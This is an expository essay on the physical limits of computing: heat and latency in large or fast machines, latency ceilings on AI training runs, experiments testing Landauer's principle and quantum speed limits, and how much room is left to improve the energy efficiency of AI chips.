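A computer can shed more heat than its own surface allows by pumping coolant through its interior to radiators of any size outside, much as blood carries heat away from the brain. But the coolant channels take up room, and the outer layers need channels for all the heat from farther in. In the model from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, the volume left for computing therefore grows only as the square of the radius.

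The post considers a sphere one kilometer in radius, filled with a proposed type of logic that gives off about 62,000 watts per cubic meter. At full speed, only about 0.5% of the sphere could compute, and coolant channels would fill the rest. The post gives this share as 0.1%, but that does not follow from its formula. If the logic ran at 3% of full speed with reversible operations, it would give off a thousandth of the heat, and 86% of the sphere could compute.

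Signal delay and heat together constrain a fast mind much more than either does alone. If a machine performs the same operations as a brain, with the same energy per operation, but faster, its power rises in proportion to the speed-up. Sandberg estimates that signal delay reduces its maximum width by the same factor, so its maximum volume falls by the cube of that factor. Heat per unit of volume therefore rises as the fourth power of the speed-up.

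| Speed-up | Greatest width | Power | Heat per cubic centimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 meters | 20 megawatts | 0.0014 watts |
| 10 million | 3 meters | 200 megawatts | 14 watts |
| 100 million | 30 centimeters | 2,000 megawatts | 140,000 watts |

At a speed-up of a million, the machine gives off only a tenth as much heat per cubic centimeter as a brain does. At ten million, it is hot but still within the range of computer chips. At a hundred million, cooling it is hopeless, because water that warms by 50 degrees would have to be supplied at 9.5 cubic meters per second, enough to fill the machine's volume 670 times a second.

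A mind that needed signals to cross it as often as they cross a brain would have to be several times narrower, so the heat would become unmanageable sooner. Because power density rises with the fourth power of speed, cutting the energy per operation to a ten-thousandth would allow only a tenfold increase in speed at the same power density.

Cooling also adds delay. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* notes that cooling dense processors requires longer wires between them. Past a certain density, moving the parts closer together no longer helps, because the space between them must hold coolant.

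Heat also limits molecular-scale computers, even at the Landauer limit. Sandberg calculated that a molecular machine with 10<sup>12</sup> bits per cubic centimeter, each erased 10<sup>15</sup> times per second, would produce 2.8 million watts per cubic centimeter and vaporize.

### Planet-sized machines

Sandberg sketched several enormous computers to show how differently these tradeoffs can turn out. One of them, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometers and nearly twice the mass of the Earth. A solid diamond sphere much larger than this would collapse under its own weight. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross the sphere.

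Most of Zeus is wiring. Its processors form a layer 1.35 kilometers thick around the outside, and the connections fill about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, even if only one connection in a hundred is long. Vitanyi had found that, in general, networks with short routes between all their processors need long wires. The human brain has a similar layout, with much of its processing in a thin outer cortex and long-range wiring beneath.

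The processors in Zeus switch every trillionth of a second, so tens of billions of switching steps pass while a signal crosses the sphere. To stay at 4 kelvin, Zeus can give off only 10<sup>10</sup> watts, about the output of ten large power stations. That is enough power for 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> bit erasures per second. At Sandberg's upper estimate of 10<sup>49</sup> operations per second, fewer than one operation in 10<sup>16</sup> could erase a bit. Almost all of the computing in Zeus must therefore be reversible, and Zeus also needs enough shielding to keep errors from cosmic rays extremely rare.

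Uranos, another of the designs, is a swarm of computers orbiting a star like the Sun at the Earth's distance. It has far more energy and surface area, and could erase nearly 10<sup>46</sup> bits per second. But a signal between two of its parts takes 11 minutes on average, which a mind running a million times faster than a person would experience as about 21 years. This delay would prevent Uranos from working as a single fast mind, though it could hold a vast population of them.

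A large, slow machine has the highest total throughput. Logic running at 3% of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat, so a sphere cooled only by its own surface can be a thousand times as wide. It then performs about 30 million times as many operations per second, though it needs a billion times as much material. The region that can stay in step becomes only about 32 times as wide, so it spans a smaller fraction of the machine.

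### How delay limits a training run

Delay matters for AI even in computers far smaller than a planet. Sandberg quotes the network engineer David Clark, who said that money can fix a shortage of bandwidth but not latency, because "You can't bribe God". Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reach a similar conclusion about training large AI models, using a model published by Epoch AI in 2024.

Training adjusts a model in a long series of steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, and the errors in its predictions determine how to change its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Each step has to wait for the one before. Within a step, the data pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Adding chips shortens neither sequence, so Amdahl's law applies. For a run of three months, the calculation goes as follows:

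1. A model with 100 blocks of layers performs about 400 matrix multiplications in sequence per step, two per block in each direction.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, because of overheads within the chip and delays in the network. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion steps in three months.
3. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can process about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.
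4. By a standard rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

A larger run could not finish in three months, however many chips it used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall at a much smaller size, from about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, because splitting the work among more chips means that each spends more of its time moving data. Developers could get past that point by buying more chips and using them less efficiently. When the two wrote, the largest training run was about 100 times smaller, and at the rate runs were growing, they would reach 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in about three years.

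The ceiling of 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP is a limit of current technology. Light could travel 2.7 kilometers during the 9-microsecond delay, so much of the delay comes from chips, switches and software. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction in delay may be possible. This would raise the ceiling a hundredfold, because the ceiling rises as the square of the reduction. The ceiling also rises as the square of the batch size, but increasing the batch size eventually stops helping, and no one knows exactly at what size. On the most optimistic assumption, the ceiling is 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, and a training run that large would use more energy than the world uses in a year. Even 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money may well limit training runs before time does.

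The exact numbers in this early estimate are not very reliable, but in 2026 Genewein and colleagues still listed memory bandwidth and the connections between chips as possible bottlenecks. They warned that moving data could take up most of the running time as models grow.

In this model, the largest possible training run also grows as the square of the time available, so shorter rounds of self-improvement would be limited to much smaller runs. A run that had to finish in a day would be limited to less than 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of the three-month maximum. An AI developer could not shorten its rounds from months to days and keep training ever larger models from scratch, unless it also cut the delays or found methods with fewer sequential steps.

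### The cubic limit on growth

If growth continues for long enough, the speed of light also limits the total amount of computing. A civilization that starts to expand today can have reached a distance of at most ct after a time t, and so a volume of at most (4/3)πc³t³. If matter and energy are spread fairly evenly, the resources it can reach grow at most as the cube of time. Vitanyi's argument uses the same geometry but starts from the number of units and works out the time.

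Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Suppose a civilization already uses the entire output of the Sun and doubles its energy use every year. After 14 years it needs the output of about 16,000 suns, but only a few dozen stars lie within 14 light-years. Under cubic growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. The next doubling takes at least 260 years after a thousand years of expansion, and at least 260,000 years after a million.

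Computing power can grow faster than the supply of matter and energy as long as each kilogram of hardware keeps improving. If Lloyd's limit holds, present hardware can improve by about 31 orders of magnitude, or 103 doublings, which would take about a century at one doubling a year. After that, computing power could grow only as fast as the supply of matter and energy. Jordan's objection to Lloyd's limit leaves some doubt about the exact limit per kilogram, but with any finite limit, exponential growth in computing power cannot last forever, and most of the later growth would consist of new computers many light-years apart.

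## Laboratory tests of the limits

Nobody tested the Landauer limit until 2012, 51 years after Landauer proposed it, because the heat from erasing one bit is far too small for a thermometer to register. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014), the tests became possible after experimenters learned to shape the forces on a microscopic particle almost at will and theorists worked out how to calculate work and heat from the particle's recorded path. This method avoids measuring the heat directly, but it counts only the energy exchanged with the particle and leaves out the equipment around it.

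### Erasing a bit slowly

In *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto fully describe the first test, which they had published with three colleagues in 2012. They stored one bit in the position of a glass bead, two micrometers wide, in water. A laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second gave the bead two places to rest, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the spots from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the whole container so that the water dragged the bead toward 0, and raised the barrier again.

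Because of friction, the heat above the limit should be inversely proportional to the duration τ of the push. The measurements fit this rule:

heat = A + B/τ

The formula A + B/t describes the heat released by a push of duration t. The best fit gave A = 0.72 kT, 4% above the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. With A fixed at that limit, B is 8.15 kT times one second. The heat released is then 3.4 times the limit for a five-second push, 2.2 times for ten seconds and 1.3 times for forty seconds.

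The experiment had two weaknesses. The bead ended on the wrong side in about 5% of runs or more, because the barrier was still low when the push stopped. An erasure that succeeds with probability p has a lower minimum, kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is only 0.49 kT for p = 0.95. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged the heat over the successful runs alone, as an approximation to complete erasure. They also did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, and relied on simulations that put it at about 10% of the limit. (The paper gives this heat as 0.7 kT, apparently a misprint for 0.07 kT.)

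Jun and colleagues avoided both problems with a feedback trap. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a particle 0.2 micrometers wide. A computer then calculated the force that a pair of wells would exert at that position, and electrodes applied that force. The wells existed only in the software, so the experimenters knew their shape exactly and could put a barrier of 13 kT between them.

The researchers also ran a control experiment. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, tilted the wells to one side, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. The control omitted the tilt, so the particle was equally likely to end up on either side. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for the erasure and 0.05 ± 0.03 kT for the control. Both procedures destroy the old value of the bit, but only the erasure halves the number of possible states and requires about kT ln 2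 of work.

The limit applies to the average energy used per cycle. Single cycles often used less energy than the limit because random kicks from water molecules pushed the particle the right way. At a cycle time of 15 seconds, roughly what the particle needs to wander from one well to the other, the fitted average is three times the limit.

Norton's objection to reversible computing concerns the entropy created by the whole apparatus, so the near-zero result for the control does not refute it. The 5-milliwatt laser that lit the particle emitted about 26 billion billion times the Landauer limit in a 15-second cycle.

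In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits*, Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2016) used magnets, which store data on hard disks, because a bead in water is unlike a computer part. They made an array of flat nickel-iron magnets, each less than 100 nanometers across, that could point up or down. A magnetic field from the side removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field pushed the magnets into the chosen one. They calculated the energy loss from how far the magnetization lagged behind the fields. One full sweep of the field took 20 minutes.

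Hong and colleagues report averages of 1.0 ± 0.22 kT for one set of runs and 1.45 ± 0.35 kT for five trials at room temperature, which are 1.4 and 2.1 times the limit. They attribute most of the excess to magnets misaligned by about a degree. The measurements are much less precise than those of Jun and colleagues, and the expected rise with temperature between 300 and 400 kelvin was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The measurements also exclude the energy needed to produce the magnetic fields.

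Better evidence on how the limit depends on temperature comes from experiments near absolute zero. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes one by Koski and colleagues, who used a single electron on a pair of tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin. They did the reverse of erasure, extracting nearly kT ln 2 of work for each bit of information they had about the electron. At that temperature, kT ln 2 is about 3,000 times smaller than at room temperature.

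### The cost of erasing faster

Friction with water made the early experiments slow. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, instead used a cantilever, a microscopic beam that vibrates 1,270 times a second in air. An electric force, switched by a fast feedback circuit, gave it two resting positions, or wells. In 2,000 slow erasures, the cantilever ended in the right position every time. Merging the two wells took 0.702 ± 0.006 kT of work on average, and moving the merged well back to its starting position took no measurable work. A 100-millisecond cycle took 10% more work than the limit.

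The table compares the four devices. For the two particles, the last column comes from the fitted formulas.

| Memory | Very slow erasure, in units of kT ln 2 | Time for an erasure within 10% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bead in a laser trap (Bérut and colleagues) | 1.04 | 2 minutes |
| Particle in a feedback trap (Jun and colleagues) | 1.02 ± 0.04 | 5 minutes |
| Nanomagnets (Hong and colleagues) | 1.4 ± 0.3 and 2.1 ± 0.5 | not reached |
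| Cantilever (Dago and colleagues) | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 0.1 seconds |

The three precise results agree on the limit, although the time needed to approach it varies by a factor of about 3,000. The limit is therefore a property of erasure, while the extra energy needed to erase faster depends on the device.

A cantilever in air has little friction, but fast erasure still takes extra work because it warms the cantilever. *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes* (Dago and Bellon, 2021) compares merging the wells to squeezing a gas of one particle into half its volume. If the squeeze is slow, the heat escapes as it forms and the work is kT ln 2. If it is fast, the gas warms up and pushes back harder. If no heat escapes during the squeeze, the temperature doubles and the work is kT, 44% above the limit. Dago and Bellon measured this warming during fast erasures,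 and their model reproduced it without any adjustable parameters.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues report the newest test in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026). They trained a neural network on a simulated cantilever to find the best way to move the wells, then ran its solutions on a real one. For slow erasures, the extra work was inversely proportional to the time, as before. This rule broke down for erasures shorter than about two milliseconds, the time the cantilever needs to settle, and the work then rose only about a quarter as steeply.

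The rule for slow erasures would predict 4.9 kT for an erasure lasting 0.9 milliseconds. Barros and colleagues calculate an idealized minimum of 2.1 kT, about three times the Landauer limit, and the learned method came close to this minimum. Between 0.1% and 1% of the fast erasures failed, but the simple method used in earlier experiments did not work at all at these speeds.

Energy left in the cantilever also affects the next erasure. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (2023) points out that a memory with little friction stays warm for a long time after a fast erasure, because reducing friction also slows the escape of heat. A processor would have to erase the same bit repeatedly, so it would need either pauses or a method that works on a warm memory. Barros and colleagues had earlier found that a learned method could stay reliable over several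 erasures in a row.

None of these devices is close to a useful computer. A 0.9-millisecond erasure takes 1.6 million times as long as a clock cycle of an H100 chip. At a failure rate of 0.1%, erasing a billion such bits would produce a million errors. Much smaller and stiffer devices could be faster, and Dago and colleagues suggest oscillators with higher frequencies, but the shortest published erasures take about half a millisecond.

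### Atoms and qubits at the quantum speed limit

To test a quantum speed limit, an experimenter has to measure how much a quantum state has changed and the average and spread of its energy. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021) did this in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, using atoms in an optical lattice, a row of tiny traps made of laser light.

The experimenters used a laser pulse to put each atom into a superposition of two internal states, then suddenly shifted the trap for one of them. That part of the atom's matter wave began to slide down the side of its trap, while the other part stayed in the starting state. A second laser pulse made the two parts interfere. The strength of the interference showed how much they still overlapped, and the signal's initial change gave the average energy and its spread.

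Ness and colleagues repeated this for 34 combinations of starting state and shift. Every result stayed within both the Margolus–Levitin limit, which depends on the average energy, and the older Mandelstam–Tamm limit, which depends on the spread of energy. In most cases the Mandelstam–Tamm limit was stricter throughout. With small shifts, the Margolus–Levitin limit became stricter at later times.

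For most settings, halfway through the Mandelstam–Tamm minimum time, an atom's state had moved about 95% as far from its starting state as the limit allows. But after small shifts, where the Margolus–Levitin limit matters, the atoms never came near a state fully distinguishable from the starting one, so they did not complete a bit flip.

In *Quantum highway*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) prepared a superconducting qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and watched it evolve into a state fully distinguishable from the starting one. This took about 40 nanoseconds, the minimum under both limits. They also tested a chain of six qubits and a grid of nine. According to the theory for these larger systems, the state also cannot change more slowly than a minimum speed.

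The Margolus–Levitin formula gives a minimum average energy of 4 × 10<sup>-27</sup> joules for a flip in 40 nanoseconds, about a millionth of kT at room temperature. This is the energy in the mathematical description of the qubit relative to a microwave signal, and it excludes the energy used by the microwave equipment and the refrigerator. The flip takes about 70 times as long as an H100 clock cycle, so a device can reach the quantum limit for its energy and still be slower than an ordinary chip that is far from its own limit.

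The simple limits can also underestimate how long a process must take. *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020) reports an experiment that moved atoms between two places as fast as possible without spoiling their quantum state. Ness and colleagues note that the Mandelstam–Tamm formula gives far too short a time for this kind of transport. This matters for computing because a computer has to move information as well as flip bits.

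These experiments confirm theorems that follow from quantum mechanics, so a violation would have been very surprising. They support Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second much less strongly, because it comes from applying the same theorem to an energy 43 orders of magnitude larger than the qubit's. They also do not address Jordan's objection, because they measure only the time between distinguishable states.

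### Changing a bit without erasing it

If Landauer was right, a device that changes a bit without discarding information can release less than kT ln 2 as heat. Jun and colleagues' control experiment supports this for a particle, and others have tested it in electrical circuits. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge gradually through a resistor. When the circuit kept the information, it lost far less than kT ln 2.

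*Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a measurement on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. A reversible operation lost 0.01 kT, which is one-seventieth of the Landauer limit (kT ln 2) and one three-thousandth of the bit's energy. Operations that discarded information lost much more than the limit. This is good evidence against the old belief that a machine must lose the energy associated with each bit.

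Whole circuits are much further from the limit. Frank and Edwards simulated adiabatic shift registers, simple circuits that pass bits along a line, in two older chipmaking processes at Sandia National Laboratories. Losses fell to a few attojoules (10<sup>-18</sup> joules) per transistor, around a thousand times the Landauer limit. Sandia sent a test chip design for manufacture in 2020, but these figures come from simulations. Frank and Edwards list a more detailed simulation and a prototype of their resonator as future work.

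In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested a chip that combined adiabatic circuits with resonators, and announced that it had recovered part of the circuits' energy. This is a step beyond simulation, because the power supply is the hardest part of the design to make efficient. However, the test circuits were small and lacked the memory and communication of a complete processor.

Researchers at Yokohama National University built MANA, a four-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches, and ran parts of it at 2.5 gigahertz. They put the loss at 1.4 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per switching operation, about half the Landauer limit at room temperature. But MANA works at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is 4 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules, so each operation loses about 35 times that much. Its gates switch adiabatically but discard information as ordinary gates do. Discarding information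 accounts for little of the heat until losses fall much closer to the limit.

### From a gate to a processor

MANA has to be refrigerated, and a real refrigerator can need around a thousand joules of work for each joule of heat it removes at 4.2 kelvin. At that rate, each switching operation takes 1.4 × 10<sup>-18</sup> joules from the power socket, about 500 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. MANA's designers estimated that the technology would still use about 80 times less energy than comparable semiconductor circuits. That would be a large gain, but MANA is a four-bit processor with very little memory, so it is weak evidence of how much energy a data center would use.

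Room-temperature adiabatic chips need no refrigeration, but their clock supply loses some energy. An example with invented numbers shows how a large energy saving in the gates can become a smaller saving overall. An ordinary chip uses 100 units of energy per cycle in its logic, all of which becomes heat, and another 100 in memory and communication.

| | Logic gates | Clock supply | Memory and communication | Total |
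|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip | 100 | – | 100 | 200 |
| Adiabatic gates, perfect supply | 1 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| Adiabatic gates, supply that loses 9 units | 1 | 9 | 100 | 110 |

Energy recovery could cut the energy used by a processor's gates to a hundredth, that used by the logic and its power supply together to a tenth, and that used by the whole processor to a little more than half. A claimed saving therefore means little unless its author says which parts of the machine it covers. The comparison should also use machines that do the same work in the same time, since adiabatic gates switch slowly.

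The erasure experiments make it very unlikely that the Landauer limit is wrong by more than a few percent for a single bit. They also show that nothing in the physics of one bit prevents a device from reaching the limit. A processor is a different problem because its billions of bits have to work quickly, almost without error and in step with one another. The experiments with the lowest losses used one bit, or many identical bits under a single control. Settling how much energy reversible hardware can save would require running an ordinary program on a complete reversible processor and measuring the power it draws from the socket.

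## Measurements of chips and data centers

Measurements of the energy used by ordinary, irreversible computers go back to the 1940s. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures of about 100 joules per operation at that time, microjoules (millionths of a joule) on early personal computers, nanojoules (billionths) on a Pentium III and picojoules (trillionths) on NVIDIA's P100, an AI chip from 2016. Energy per operation therefore fell by about 14 orders of magnitude in 70 years, though this estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten because the machines did not all perform the same kind of operation.

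The energy efficiency of computers improved fastest before 2000. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. According to *Sustainable Computing* (2022), a revised analysis put the doubling time at 2.6 years from 2000 onward. Over a decade, the old rate multiplies efficiency by 83 and the new one by 14.

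The energy efficiency of supercomputers has grown at the slower rate. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient ones went from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, a factor of 14.5, with little improvement since. AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that their efficiency doubles every two years, or grows by a factor of 32 per decade.

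### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speeds leveled off around 2005 because chipmakers could no longer rely on Dennard scaling, a rule from the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. This also explains part of the slowdown in efficiency. A transistor that switches f times per second uses power in proportion to fCV², where C is the capacitance it has to charge and V is the voltage. If every length on the chip shrinks by a factor of 1.4, C falls by the same factor. If V does too, the clock can run 1.4 times as fast while each transistor uses half the power. Twice as many transistors fit on a square centimeter, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

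The rule failed when the voltage could not fall much further. Thermal motion carries some electrons over the barrier even when a transistor is off, and at room temperature about ten times as many get through for every 60 millivolts the barrier is lowered. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that this leakage rose from 0.01% of switching power in chips with one-micrometer features to roughly 10% at 100 nanometers. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink with a faster clock doubles the heat per square centimeter. Chipmakers therefore kept clock speeds roughly the same and used the extra transistors to do more things at once.

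Growth slowed most in serial speed, the rate at which a processor works through a single sequence of instructions. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* quotes figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson that put this growth at 52% a year in the 1980s and 3% a year by 2018. The time serial speed takes to double therefore rose from less than two years to 23.

Throughput growth also slowed. Frank and Edwards find that the average performance of the world's top 500 supercomputers grew about 460-fold per decade before 2013 and 28-fold per decade afterward. They suggest that the slowdown was a delayed effect of the clock plateau, because designers took a few years to run out of other ways to improve performance.

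They also compare Frontier, from 2022, with ASCI Red, from 1997, each the world's fastest supercomputer in its day. Frontier performs 41,570 times as many FLOP per joule. Better transistors account for a factor of about 200, and better system designs for a factor of about 208.

Clock speeds may have to fall. In the industry roadmap that Frank and Edwards use, transistor density rises much faster than energy efficiency. If chipmakers used all that density in 2037 without producing more heat per square centimeter, they would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz processor to about 440 megahertz.

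### What present AI chips achieve

NVIDIA's H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>, according to Epoch AI in 2024. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP per second for NVIDIA's B200, which is from the generation after the H100. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that power, the B200 would perform about 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> 4-bit FLOP per joule.

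NVIDIA's newer Rubin processor performs 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> 4-bit FLOP per second and accounts for 2,500 watts of a data center's power, including cooling, networking and other overhead. That is 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. The chip alone must be more efficient, perhaps by a factor of two, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data center's power draw at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. All these figures assume peak speed, which real programs don't reach.

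Some of the recent progress cannot be repeated. Halving the number of bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues collected typical values for energy use inside a modern computer. The table lists them in femtojoules (10<sup>-15</sup> joules) and as multiples of the Landauer limit at room temperature. The exact values vary with the hardware and the task.

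| Operation | Energy in femtojoules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1 to 100 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | about 150 | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 | 210 million |
| Fetching a bit from main memory | about 5,000 | 1.7 billion |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy of one FLOP. The arithmetic takes more energy than the fetch only if the program uses the number hundreds of times once it is on the chip.

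Much of a processor's switching power goes to charging wires. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, and on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimeter. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one centimeter takes about 1,000 femtojoules. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but the capacitance of a centimeter of wire hardly depends on how thin the wire is. In the industry's roadmaps, it stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022. The distance across a chip has not shrunk along with the transistors either, and a modern chip contains kilometers of wire. Magen and colleagues found in 2004 that wires already took about half of a processor's switching power, and Ho and colleagues think wires probably take most of it now.

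The obvious ways to reduce the capacitance of a chip's wires have drawbacks. A thinner wire has slightly less capacitance but much more resistance, so signals slow down. Better insulation between the wires could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires farther apart makes the chip larger, so signals have to travel farther.

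### A limit for silicon chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient an ordinary chip could ever become. They considered CMOS processors that work with 4-bit numbers and turn the energy of every switch into heat, which leaves out reversible chips. The energy of one FLOP is then

E = Q<sub>S</sub>N<sub>T</sub> + C<sub>L</sub>LNV²

where the first term is for transistors and the second for wires.

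Q<sub>S</sub> is the heat from switching one transistor. The signal has to be well above thermal noise, so Q<sub>S</sub> is taken to be between 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> and 10<sup>-18</sup> joules, about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. N<sub>T</sub> is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP. A minimal circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at a time, so the lower value is 30. Real chips need many more transistors for control. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve its 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many per operation as a bare multiplier would need. The upper value is therefore 3,000.

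In the second term, C<sub>L</sub> is the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, L is the average length of a wire, and N is the number of wires the chip charges per FLOP. N also ranges from 30 to 3,000 in the model. Ho and colleagues assume that C<sub>L</sub> can fall to a tenth of its present value at best. They infer from the H100's power that the H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire per transistor, and expect this length to shrink with the transistors to between 12.5 and 190 nanometers.

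The range used for the supply voltage V is 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with around 0.7 volts today. The energy the wires need is proportional to V squared, so they need 36 times less at 0.1 volts than at 0.6. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. But its current when on would then be only four times its current when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved.

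Leakage matters little in modern chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, which would waste 520 watts while idle if they leaked at the rates of older transistors. Chipmakers have since adopted FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised channel and shuts it off more firmly. At the rate measured for FinFETs, 80 billion transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt. The final formula therefore has no term for leakage, although it might need one at very low voltages.

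If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 5.2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules per FLOP and the wires use 5.5 × 10<sup>-17</sup>, which would allow 9.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew the quantities at random many times. In each draw, the larger of the two terms makes up most of the sum, so their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, each FLOP uses about 74,000 times the Landauer limit. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

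The estimate is optimistic because it counts the short wires around the arithmetic units but leaves out the main memory. Fetching one 4-bit number from main memory today takes as much energy as 94,000 FLOP would at the limit. A chip near the limit would need memory that uses far less energy, or programs that use each fetched number about 100,000 times.

### How much room is left

Ho and colleagues converted their limit to 16 bits to compare it with the H100. The circuitry in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the H100's efficiency, and they summarize the remaining room for improvement as a factor of 50 to 1,000.

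The table repeats the calculation for newer chips. The 16-bit figure for the B200 is based on a quarter of its 4-bit speed, assuming that each halving of the precision doubles the speed.

| Chip and precision | FLOP per joule | Limit | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 207 times |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 130 times |
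| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 520 times |
| Rubin, 4-bit, with site overheads | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 340 times |

The B200 appears twice because the result depends heavily on precision. In the model, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per FLOP by a factor of 16, but real chips gain only about a factor of four because they use much of their energy outside the multipliers. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would take about 14 years from the B200 generation to reach the 16-bit limit and 19 to reach the 4-bit limit. If the estimated limit is off by a factor of five, these dates would shift by about five years.

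In October 2023, Frank and Edwards gave a much smaller figure, estimating that conventional CMOS was only about a factor of ten from its limit. They wrote that the roadmap left room to cut the energy of a logic signal by a factor of about two, and that perhaps another factor of four was possible before thermal noise became a problem.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Frank and Edwards estimate the energy of one logic signal, while Ho and colleagues estimate FLOP per joule, which also improves when a chip needs fewer signals per FLOP. Frank and Edwards also assume that the circuit around the transistor stays largely the same. Wires, connected gates and other parts of the circuit raise the energy of a signal to 30 or 40 times what the transistors alone need. The roadmap does little to change this, since the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48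 nanometers to 38 by 2037. Ho and colleagues let the spacing fall as low as 2.5 nanometers, and the wires shrink in proportion.

Voltage accounts for some of the rest. Frank and Edwards calculate that running conventional logic at 0.245 volts would cut the energy per signal to about a sixth of the roadmap's final value, but they doubt transistors would still be reliable with so little energy.

Frank and Edwards's estimate is the better guide for about the next ten years, because it is based on devices that chipmakers plan to build. A chip would need shorter wires, a lower voltage and leaner circuits all at once to get the full factor of 200, and these goals partly conflict. Neither estimate covers how efficient other kinds of computers could be.

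Energy is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, while the chip itself costs $30,000. If chips become much cheaper and electricity doesn't, the limit on FLOP per joule will also limit FLOP per dollar.

### How fast a language model can write

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Its serial speed is therefore the number of tokens per second it produces for a single user. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, explain that for every token the chip must read the model's parameters and a cache of intermediate results from the text so far from memory, so the speed of the memory determines this serial speed.

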